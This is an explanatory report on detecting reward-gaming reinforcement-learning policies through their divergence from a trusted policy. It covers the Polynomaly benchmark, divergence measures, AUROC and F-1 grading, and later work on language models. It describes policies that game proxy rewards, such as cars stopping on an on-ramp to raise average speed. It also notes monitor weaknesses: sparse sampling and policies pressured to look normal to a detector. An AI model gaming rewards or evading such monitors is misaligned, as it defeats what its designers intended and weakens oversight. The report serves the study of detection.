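# Detecting reward-gaming policies by their divergence from a trusted reference policy

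## The detection problem and how two policies are compared

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical score, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts software, usually a neural network, so that its actions earn more of it. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure, so a system can score very well while doing badly at what the designer wanted. One way to catch this is to compare the system's choices with those of a system people already trust, and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this idea into a test for detectors. Their main example of the failure involves a car on a highway on-ramp.

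### The on-ramp

The example comes from a traffic simulator. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as possible and slowing down when the car in front gets too close. A neural network sets the acceleration of each of the remaining few, using the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The researchers wanted short commutes without much speeding up and braking. In this version of the task, they rewarded average speed instead of commute time.

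The two sound nearly the same, and for small networks the swap did little harm. Those networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so average speed went up. Average commute time got much worse, because the people in the stopped cars were going nowhere. (Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. If one car merges among twenty and all twenty-one then drive at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stays put and the other twenty drive at 25, the average is 23.8. The score has risen by 19% and one journey never ends.)

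A network like this is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. The probabilities for one state are the policy's *action distribution* in that state. A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy in its environment. Average speed is the *proxy reward*, the measurable score that training pushes up, and the commute-based score is the *true reward*, which reflects what the designers want. Stopping on the ramp is *reward gaming*, which means reaching a high proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for the same thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a narrower use of "gaming" that excludes tampering with the sensor or memory that produces the score. They find this distinction somewhat imprecise, and the rest of this report does not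 depend on it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward gaming by comparison with a base policy. A policy trained on the proxy is gaming if its true reward falls below that of the base policy. In the traffic case, the base policy is a model of ordinary human driving, so a mediocre policy that still earns more true reward than this model is not gaming. A reference policy can therefore be part of the definition of what is to be detected.

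### Why look for gaming without the true reward

In a traffic simulator, the obvious way to detect reward gaming is to compute commute times. Pan and colleagues point out that in other settings the true reward may be available only sporadically or never. They give the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but can only measure clicks and watch time.

Skalse and colleagues proved that it is nearly impossible in general to write a proxy reward that cannot be gamed. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The condition is less strict for a finite set of policies, but a designer seldom knows in advance which policies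 training will produce.

Checking beforehand that the proxy and the true reward are correlated doesn't help much either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 rollouts, once early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward, and found gaming even where the correlation was clearly positive. The on-ramp task was the only one they tested with a negative correlation. However, when Laidlaw and colleagues sampled traffic from a model of human driving, they found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes. The correlation depends on who is driving. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people "hardly ever stop indefinitely on on-ramps", so average speed looks like a good score in data from human drivers. It stops being a good score only in states that human drivers avoid, which is the main reason to think that departure from a familiar policy might reveal gaming.

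The change can also be abrupt. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on nine proxies in four simulators, covering traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. Past a certain network size, the behaviour changed qualitatively, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Extrapolating the trend in true reward from smaller networks would not have predicted it. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern within a single training run, where both rewards rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

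Pan and colleagues therefore give the detector a *trusted policy* as a substitute for the true reward. People have checked this policy and found it acceptable, though it may not be the best available. Pan and colleagues used small to medium-sized networks for this because the small ones reached a reasonable true reward without gaming. People need to judge the true reward carefully for only one policy, and each new policy is then compared with it. On the ramp, the trusted policy merges and the new one stops, and a detector can detect that difference without data on commute times. However, a difference doesn't show that the new policy is worse, since a policy that merged more smoothly than the trusted one would also differ.

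### An ordinary input and an unusual policy

Pan and colleagues call their task anomaly detection, a phrase that more often refers to unusual inputs. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, describe anomaly detectors as tools that warn human operators of potential hazards, and one of the established research areas they list is out-of-distribution detection. There the question is whether an input resembles the data on which a network trained. Somebody feeds random noise to an image classifier, for instance, and the detector ought to notice that this is no photograph. (In 2021, by their account, detectors for large-scale images still could not do this reliably.)

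A detector that checked only inputs would not flag the moment when the stopped car began to brake, because a car on a ramp with traffic passing alongside is an ordinary input. The unusual part is the response, and detecting it requires a standard for how a policy normally responds to this input, which the trusted policy provides. Unusual responses aren't fully separate from unusual inputs, because an unusual policy soon leads to unusual states, such as a car that has stood on a ramp for several minutes. Some methods use this effect and compare the states that two policies visit (their occupancy measures) instead of their actions.

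When the detector raises an alarm, the system can flag the case for human review or switch to a conservative fallback policy, according to a post on AI safety research that Hendrycks co-wrote. If the detector is built around a trusted policy, that policy is an obvious fallback.

### Measuring the difference in one state

Take a single state. Let $P$ be the unknown policy's action distribution in that state and $Q$ the trusted policy's, so that $P(a)$ is the probability that the unknown policy takes action $a$. The most widely used measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

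$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a weighted sum over actions. Each term is the logarithm of the unknown policy's probability for an action divided by the trusted policy's, weighted by the unknown policy's probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. For continuous actions such as an acceleration, the sum becomes an integral.

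KL divergence depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$, and it is infinite if the unknown policy ever takes an action to which the trusted policy gives probability zero, however rare the action. Despite these drawbacks, it remains the standard measure for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes tracking KL divergence from a reference model as the default during training but insufficient alone, because a policy can exploit a rare feature of its output while barely changing the total divergence.

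The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

The midpoint gives some probability to every action that either policy takes, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, notes that it never exceeds $\log 2$ (about 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit), even when the two distributions have no outcome in common. If a fair coin decides which of the two policies acts, and an observer sees only the action, the divergence is the average amount of information that the action gives about the coin flip. Its one practical drawback is with continuous actions. Nielsen points out that no exact formula exists for two Gaussian distributions, so a programmer has to approximate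 the divergence numerically.

The third measure is the Hellinger distance, which works with square roots of probabilities:

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2}.$$

It is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. It is also a metric, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Its square lacks this property, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, although the square root of that divergence has it.

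Hellinger figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition. Pan and colleagues' "Hellinger" formula has no outer square root, so it gives the squared distance $H^2$. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that some authors also define the Hellinger distance as the square. Others, including Gibbs and Su, omit the factor of one half, which raises the maximum distance from 1 to $\sqrt2$.

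### A worked example

Simplify the on-ramp to three actions. In some state near the merge, the two policies choose as follows.

| Action | Unknown $P$ | Trusted $Q$ | Midpoint $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Hold speed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

For $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, braking contributes $0.7\ln(0.7/0.2)=0.877$, holding speed contributes $-0.081$ and accelerating contributes $-0.161$, for a total of 0.635 nats. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, is 0.676 nats.

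For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)$ is 0.155 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)$ is 0.148 nats. Their average is 0.151 nats, or 0.218 bits, so one observed action provides a little over a fifth of the information an observer would need to be certain which policy chose it.

The quickest route to the Hellinger distance is to multiply the two probabilities for each action, take square roots and add them up:

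$$\sqrt{0.14}+\sqrt{0.06}+\sqrt{0.05}=0.843.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives a squared distance of 0.157, and its square root, the distance, is about 0.40. Under the convention of Gibbs and Su, the distance is 0.56 and its square is 0.31. People use the name "Hellinger distance" for all four of these quantities.

If the trusted policy instead never brakes in this state and splits its choices evenly between the other two actions, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ becomes infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises to 0.349 nats and the squared Hellinger distance to 0.460, both large but usable. The chi-squared divergence, which matters for the theory, is also infinite here, and it grows faster than KL as the trusted policy's probability of braking approaches zero.

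Using the squared Hellinger distance instead of the distance itself can change which of two policies a detector ranks as further from the trusted policy over a whole rollout. It can't change the ranking in a single state, because squaring preserves the order of any two distances. Suppose one policy is at distance 0.3 from the trusted policy at each of ten steps, while another matches it exactly at eight steps and is at distance 0.9 at the other two. The first has the larger average distance (0.30 against 0.18), but the second has the larger average squared distance (0.162 against 0.09). Squaring gives more weight to brief, large departures, which may or may not be desirable in a monitor.

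### Grading a detector

The detector gives each policy a single anomaly score, such as its average distance from the trusted policy over a rollout, and flags every policy that scores above a chosen threshold. To evaluate the detector, researchers need a set of policies whose true reward they know.

Imagine seven such policies. Three are gaming, with scores of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.11, and four are acceptable, with scores of 0.31, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04. A gaming policy that the detector flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. An acceptable policy that it flags is a false positive, and one that it leaves alone is a true negative. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, set out the usual rates built from these counts:

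- *Precision* is the share of flagged policies that really are gaming.
- *Recall* is the share of gaming policies that the detector flags (the true positive rate is another name for it).
- The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable policies that the detector flags.
- The *F-1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives.

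| Threshold | Gaming flagged | Acceptable flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Pan and colleagues report the maximum F-1 over all thresholds, which is 0.75 in this example. This overstates how well the detector would do in practice, because finding the best threshold requires already knowing which policies are gaming. Flagging every policy, as in the bottom row of the table, uses no information and still gets an F-1 of 0.60. If a fraction $p$ of the policies are gaming, flagging all of them yields an F-1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.82 when $p$ is 70%, so an F-1 score means little without knowing $p$.

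The F-1 formula does not include true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for the acceptable policies it correctly leaves unflagged. Chicco and Jurman list this as one of the score's distinctive features. It calls for a small correction to Pan and colleagues, who describe a high F-1 as a sign of low false positives and high true negatives.

The other standard measure, the AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a gaming policy) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example has $3\times4=12$ such pairs. The gaming policy at 0.40 outscores all four acceptable ones, the one at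 0.28 outscores three, and the one at 0.11 outscores two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%. Correcting the order of one neighbouring pair, such as the acceptable policy at 0.31 and the gaming policy at 0.28, would add one twelfth. With so few policies, a difference of several percentage points between two detectors can result from a single pair.

Guessing gives 50%. A detector well below that does carry information, but backwards: its acceptable policies look stranger than its gaming ones.

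Even when a detector has a good AUROC, the operator still has to choose a threshold. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, notes that two classifiers with the same area under the curve may perform differently at the one threshold that matters to a user. Beam cites a result that choosing a threshold amounts to deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, and that can't be determined from any curve.

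The AUROC also does not depend on how rare gaming is. If the example had forty acceptable policies instead of four, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would stay at 75%. At the threshold of 0.10, the detector would still catch all three gaming policies, but it would also flag twenty acceptable ones, and precision would drop from 60% to 13%. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors with high recall and a low false alarm rate because operators who face mostly false alarms get tired of checking them.

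## The Polynomaly benchmark: how its detectors work and how well they did

Pan and colleagues called their detection task Polynomaly and published the data so that other researchers could test detectors on the same policies. The benchmark contains 74 trained policies, each labeled acceptable or problematic, in five subtasks. Each subtask has one trusted policy. A detector receives the trusted policy and the others without their labels, and should give the problematic ones higher scores. Pan and colleagues tested three simple detectors of their own, and each did well on some subtasks but little better than guessing on at least one. The subtasks contain so few policies that luck may explain much of this pattern.

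### The policies and their labels

Three of the subtasks use the highway on-ramp. A fourth uses a bottleneck in the same traffic simulator, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. One to four network-controlled cars drive through it among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers. The remaining subtask simulates the COVID-19 pandemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The policy controls social-distancing rules, which have five levels of strictness. Each simulated day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then tightens, loosens or keeps the rules.

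Each subtask has a proxy reward with a deliberate flaw and is named after the kind of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right terms but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly. An *ontological* error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commute time. A *scope* error measures over too small an area, for example by counting speed only near the merge. The COVID proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, an omission that Pan and colleagues class as an ontological error.

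To get policies of varying quality, they trained networks of different sizes.

| Subtask | Policies | Problematic | Acceptable | Steps per rollout | Trusted network (units in each hidden layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 3 | 270 | 96, 96 |
| On-ramp, scope | 16 | 9 | 7 | 270 | 16, 16 |
| On-ramp, ontological | 23 | 7 | 16 | 270 | 4 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 3 | 270 | 64, 64 |
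| COVID, ontological | 13 | 6 | 7 | 200 | 16, 16 |

In the ontological on-ramp subtask, large networks park their cars on the ramp. The trusted policy for this subtask has only one hidden layer of four units.

One author labeled all the policies by comparing each one's estimated true reward, averaged over 5 to 32 rollouts, with that of the others. The benchmark omits the policies judged ambiguous. This makes the task easier than an operator's, because borderline policies are presumably the hardest to classify and an operator can't set them aside.

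The labels also depend only on true reward, so a network that simply trained badly could be labelled "problematic" without gaming anything. This may have happened in the misweighted on-ramp subtask. Pan and colleagues describe two misweighted traffic proxies. True reward fell as networks grew under the proxy that underpenalises lane changes, but not under the one that underpenalises acceleration. The lane-change proxy seems to belong to the bottleneck, which would leave the acceleration proxy for the on-ramp. If so, seven of the subtask's ten policies are labelled "problematic" even though their proxy didn't cause misalignment in the main experiments. Those seven may just be the low end of an ordinary spread in true reward.

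In the COVID subtask, the label depends on a value judgement. The larger network tightens restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before there are clear signs of infection, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call this the better policy. It counts as worse because the true reward also includes the political damage from imposing rules before the public can see a reason for them.

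Larger networks were more likely to game the proxies, so the problematic policies in a subtask probably tend to be the larger ones. A detector could then score well by responding to anything that changes with size, such as how much probability a network puts on a single action. Ranking the policies by parameter count would be an easy way to check for this, but it isn't among the three detectors in the published results.

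### From rollouts to one score

The detectors turn each unknown policy into a single number in five steps.

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, for 5 rollouts in traffic or 32 in the COVID simulator.
2. Stop at regular intervals and take the state that the policy has reached. In traffic this happens every 10 steps, and in the COVID simulator at every step.
3. Feed that state to both networks and record the two action distributions. In traffic each is a distribution over accelerations, and in the COVID simulator it is three probabilities, for tightening, loosening and leaving alone.
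4. Compute the distance between the two distributions, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger measure (which in this paper is the squared distance).
5. Combine all the distances into one score by taking their mean or their range.

In symbols, let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the states at which the detector makes a comparison, $\pi_u$ the unknown policy and $\pi_t$ the trusted one. Each comparison gives a distance

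$$d_i = D\big(\pi_u(\cdot\mid s_i),\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_i)\big),$$

and the two possible scores are

$$\text{mean}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i,\qquad \text{range}=\max_i d_i-\min_i d_i.$$

A traffic rollout of 270 steps gives 27 comparisons, so five rollouts give 135. In the COVID simulator, 32 rollouts of 200 steps give 6,400 comparisons.

The procedure uses neither the true reward nor the proxy reward. It needs a simulator in which a bad policy can run without hurting anyone, and access to the action probabilities, since observed actions are only samples from them.

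The trusted policy only supplies the distribution it would have acted on in each state the unknown policy reaches; it never acts itself. Disagreement in states the unknown policy never reaches therefore doesn't affect the score. However, some of the states it does reach will be unfamiliar to the trusted network. A policy that always merges has little or no experience of standing on a ramp for several minutes, so its output there depends on whatever its training on other states happened to produce. It might give a high probability to accelerating, which would produce a large distance and a correct alarm, but it could just as easily give a high probability to staying put, in which case the distance would be small and the detector would miss the problem.

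The detector samples only every tenth step, so it can also miss a hard brake that lasts six steps, although five rollouts give it several chances to catch one.

### Mean against range

Most decisions in a long rollout don't matter much. In the pandemic simulator, if each change moves the rules by one level, a policy can go from the loosest level to the strictest in four decisions and then keep them there. Suppose that in a 200-day rollout the trusted policy would not have tightened the rules on those four days but agrees fairly well on the other 196. The made-up policies below show how each score responds, using one 200-day rollout per policy and one comparison per day.

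| Invented policy | Distances from the trusted policy | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: early lockdown | 0.05 on 196 days, 0.85 on 4 days | 0.066 | 0.80 |
| B: slightly different habits | Between 0.06 and 0.14 every day | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| C: different at every step | Between 0.80 and 0.90 every day | 0.850 | 0.10 |
| D: one odd day | 0.05 on 199 days, 0.85 on 1 day | 0.054 | 0.80 |

The four decisive days raise policy A's mean from 0.050 to 0.066. Policy B never diverges sharply, but its mean is higher because a small difference repeated 200 times adds up to more than a large one that occurs four times. Policy A would need 13 decisive days to overtake it. A's range is far larger than B's, because the range depends only on the largest and smallest distances.

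That property also causes problems with C and D. Policy C differs strongly from the trusted policy at every step, so its smallest distance is nearly as big as its largest, and its range is close to that of harmless B. Policy D differs on a single day, perhaps because the simulation reached an unusual state, and its range equals A's. A detector that makes more comparisons is more likely to include such a day. Using the largest distance without subtracting the smallest would fix the problem with C but not the one with D.

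Which score works better therefore depends on whether the harm in a task comes from a few decisions or from a steady difference in behaviour, which an operator may not know beforehand.

### What the detectors achieved

Pan and colleagues report each detector's AUROC and maximum F-1 on each subtask, and each cell below lists them in that order.

| Subtask | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
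|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, misweighting | 81.0%, 0.824 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 76.2%, 0.824 |
| On-ramp, scope | 74.6%, 0.818 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 57.1%, 0.720 |
| On-ramp, ontological | 52.7%, 0.583 | 55.4%, 0.646 | 71.4%, 0.842 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9%, 0.900 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 74.1%, 0.857 |
| COVID, ontological | 45.2%, 0.706 | 59.5%, 0.750 | 88.1%, 0.923 |

The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence and the mean Hellinger measure have AUROCs below 60% on both ontological subtasks, and the range has one below 60% on the scope subtask. The two means tie for the highest AUROC on three subtasks, and the range has the highest on the other two. Averaged over the five subtasks, the AUROCs are 68.5%, 71.9% and 73.4%, in the order of the columns.

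On the ontological on-ramp subtask, the two means do barely better than chance. This is disappointing because Pan and colleagues use this failure to introduce the problem, and a car that stops on a ramp and never merges is about as visible as reward gaming gets. The tiny trusted network may be part of the reason. The sixteen acceptable policies, which vary in size, were compared with a network that has only four hidden units. A bigger network can differ from it in many small ways and still drive well, which is how Policy B gets its high mean in the invented example. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require scoring the same 23 policies against a larger trusted network.

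The choice of score matters most on the COVID subtask, where the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence does slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger measure reaches 88.1% on the same 13 policies. This fits the idea that the early lockdown results from a few decisions.

The two means mostly agree for a mathematical reason. When two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are close, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are both approximately

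$$\frac18\sum_a\frac{\big(P(a)-Q(a)\big)^2}{Q(a)},$$

so averaging one or the other gives nearly the same number. They part company only for large disagreements. With nothing in common between the distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stops at 0.693 while the squared Hellinger distance reaches 1, which is 44% more. The mean Hellinger score therefore gives somewhat more weight to drastic differences, and the range gives them more weight still. On both ontological subtasks the AUROC rises in that order, from 52.7% to 55.4% to 71.4% on the ramp and from 45.2% to 59.5% to 88.1% in the pandemic. On the scope and misweighting subtasks the range does worst.

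Five subtasks are too few to show that the range suits ontological errors and the mean suits the other kinds, and the type of error doesn't determine how the resulting misbehaviour spreads over time. Pan and colleagues conclude only that future detectors could do better than any of their baselines. An operator who could pick the best of the three detectors for each subtask would get an average AUROC of 80.8%, about seven points above the range alone. Part of that gain would be luck, since the best of three noisy results tends to overstate how well the detector works.

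### How much weight the numbers can bear

The published results have no error bars, but some can be calculated from the counts of policies. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not in the paper. They use only its counts and scores, and assume that no two policies have exactly the same score.

The COVID subtask has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. An AUROC of 59.5% means that the detector ordered 25 of these pairs correctly. The table converts the other figures in the same way. Its last two columns give the probability that random scores would do at least as well as the best detector, and the F-1 score from flagging every policy.

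| Subtask | Pairs | Right, mean Jensen–Shannon | Right, mean Hellinger | Right, range Hellinger | Chance that guessing matches the best | F-1 from flagging all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, misweighting | 21 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 9% | 0.824 |
| On-ramp, scope | 63 | 47 | 47 | 36 | 6% | 0.720 |
| On-ramp, ontological | 112 | 59 | 62 | 80 | 6% | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 27 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 3% | 0.857 |
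| COVID, ontological | 42 | 19 | 25 | 37 | 1% | 0.632 |

On the misweighted on-ramp subtask, the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is two of the 42 pairs. These pairs provide much less information than 42 independent observations would, because they all come from the same 13 policies, and one policy with an odd score affects six or seven pairs.

Under a standard approximation, the 59.5% figure has a standard error of about 16 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 92%, so that detector could be excellent or worse than chance. The interval for the 88.1% figure runs from about 68% to the maximum of 100%, so the range-based detector does seem to detect something in the COVID subtask. However, the approximation is meant for larger samples and is hardly worth using with three acceptable policies.

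In the smallest subtasks, the chance of matching the best result by guessing can be found exactly by counting, without that approximation. In the misweighted on-ramp subtask, the 3 acceptable policies can occupy 120 combinations of places in a ranking of 10. Eleven of those combinations give an AUROC of 81.0% or more, so random scores would do this well about 9% of the time. The chance is below 5% only on the bottleneck and COVID subtasks. These probabilities understate the chance of matching the table's results by guessing, because they apply to one detector chosen in advance and each row of the table uses the best of three.

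They also do not account for chance in training. The policies in a subtask all learned from the same proxy, and retraining from different random starting points might produce a different mix of good and bad policies. A subtask would need about 150 good and 150 bad policies to narrow the 95% interval around an AUROC of 80% to plus or minus five points.

The F-1 scores need even more caution. One available threshold always flags every policy, so the maximum F-1 can never be lower than the figure in the last column. Five of the 15 published values equal that figure: all three on the misweighted on-ramp subtask, and those for the range on the scope and bottleneck subtasks. In these five cases, no threshold gave a higher F-1 than flagging every policy. Choosing the threshold in hindsight can also give a useless detector a high score. On the COVID subtask, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence has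 an AUROC below 50% but still reaches an F-1 of 0.706, compared with 0.632 from flagging every policy.

In two cases, the AUROC and the maximum F-1 together reveal the exact order in which a detector ranked the policies. On the COVID subtask, the range detector has a maximum F-1 of 0.923, or 12/13. With six problematic policies, the only way to get this score is to flag all six and one acceptable policy. The AUROC implies that five pairs of problematic and acceptable policies are in the wrong order, so that one acceptable policy must outscore five of the six problematic ones. The ranking therefore starts with one problematic policy, followed by the acceptable one, the other five problematic policies and the remaining six acceptable ones. An operator would have to accept one false alarm to catch all six problematic policies, and would catch only one of them with no false alarms.

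On the bottleneck subtask, the two means have an F-1 of 0.900, one of the highest values in the results. By the same reasoning, this threshold flags all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. A stricter threshold would have caught seven of the nine with no false alarms, for an F-1 of 0.875. Many operators would prefer the stricter threshold, but the maximum F-1 favours the looser one because most of the policies here are problematic, as they are in three of the five subtasks. Gaming policies would presumably be much rarer in most real deployments.

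Some of the published F-1 values can't be right. With 7 problematic policies out of 23, no threshold gives 0.646 (the nearest possible values are 0.636 and 0.667) or 0.842 (the nearest are 0.833 and 0.857). The three values of 0.824 on the misweighted on-ramp subtask also conflict with the AUROCs beside them. A detector gets 0.824 there by flagging every policy. For that to be its best score, it would have to misorder at least six of the 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, but the AUROCs correspond to only four or five misordered pairs. The F-1 values could be misprints, or they could come from a slightly different set of policies. All 15 AUROCs correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so they are safer to rely on.

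### Later use of the benchmark

Although the data are public, no later paper seems to have tested a new detector on Polynomaly's policies. Researchers have mostly used the simulators and flawed proxies to study how to prevent reward gaming.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call these simulators and proxies from Pan and colleagues a "reward-hacking benchmark". Their method also compares a new policy with a reference policy, but a person looks at a rollout from each and says which is better. These answers train a correction to the proxy. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the training favours lowering the reward of the worse rollout over raising that of the better one. The Polynomaly detectors can find that two policies differ but can't tell which is preferable. This method avoids that limit but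 requires human judgements. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators to train policies that are more robust to a flawed proxy. It uses only one network size per simulator, so it doesn't produce the range of network sizes that a set like Polynomaly would need.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors on Atari games, simulated robots, grid mazes and three purpose-built environments. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, with good agreement, and the combined detectors reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on them. One of the six resembles the trusted-policy approach. It learns which sequences of three actions are common in normal episodes and flags an episode whose sequences are too improbable. But the overall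 rates aren't comparable with those of the distance-based detectors, because two of the other detectors directly compare the proxy reward with the true reward, information that Polynomaly's detectors aren't given.

Detection research has also moved towards language models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merged eleven public datasets containing language-model output into one benchmark of 92,761 rows, and tested detectors on 5,021 cases. Each detector was a language model that read a prompt and a response and estimated the probability of reward hacking, without a reference policy. The best reached an AUROC of 96.2% on the pooled cases. Quan and colleagues warn that pooling can inflate this figure, because a detector gets credit for separating easy bad cases in one dataset from easy good cases in another. The same detector's AUROC averaged 94.3% when computed separately for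 each source. Polynomaly avoids this problem by reporting each subtask separately.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a reason why the older approach has attracted less interest. It judges classical anomaly detection, which relies on simple states, visitation frequencies or fixed constraints, insufficient for modern language models, whose gaming strategies can be subtler. It recommends looking at meaning and at the network's internal activity.

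Pan and colleagues also suggest that a designer could include a working detector's score in the training objective to remove the unwanted behaviour. The policy would then be under pressure to find behaviour that earns proxy reward without raising the score, and the detector would have to withstand that pressure. Polynomaly can't test this because all 74 of its policies learned without a detector in the loop, so a good result is evidence about policies that have no incentive to look normal.

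In the closest follow-up, Laidlaw and colleagues measured divergence from a trusted policy during their own training runs in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. They compared divergence in action distributions, which the Polynomaly detectors use, with divergence in the states that the policies visit.

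## What can be proved about distance from a reference policy

The distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time is its *occupancy measure*. Laidlaw and colleagues define it with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. For a policy $\pi$, let $P_t(s,a)$ be the probability that it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, counting from 0. The occupancy of that state-action pair is a weighted sum over all steps:

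$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}w_t\,P_t(s,a),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t.$$

Equivalently, suppose a run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, so that with $\gamma=0.99$ it lasts 100 steps on average. The occupancy of a state-action pair is then the probability that the policy was in that state and took that action at the last step. Summing over the actions gives the occupancy of the state alone.

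A policy's *return* is its average reward under this distribution:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This formula depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward that depends on the current state and action. If two occupancy measures are close, the returns therefore can't be far apart. An average of action distances has no such direct link to the return.

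### A car waiting on the ramp

In the first (2024) version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues use a two-state environment to prove a result about action distances. A slightly simplified version fits the on-ramp example. The car starts on the ramp, where it earns nothing. At each step it waits or merges, and once it has merged, it stays on the highway and earns 1 per step. The trusted policy merges with probability 0.1 at each step, and the new policy with probability 0.001.

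If $p$ is the probability of merging, the occupancy of the ramp is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this gives the following figures.

| | Trusted policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of merging at each step | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average wait | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Occupancy of the ramp | 0.092 | 0.910 |
| Occupancy of the highway | 0.908 | 0.090 |
| Return | 0.908 | 0.090 |

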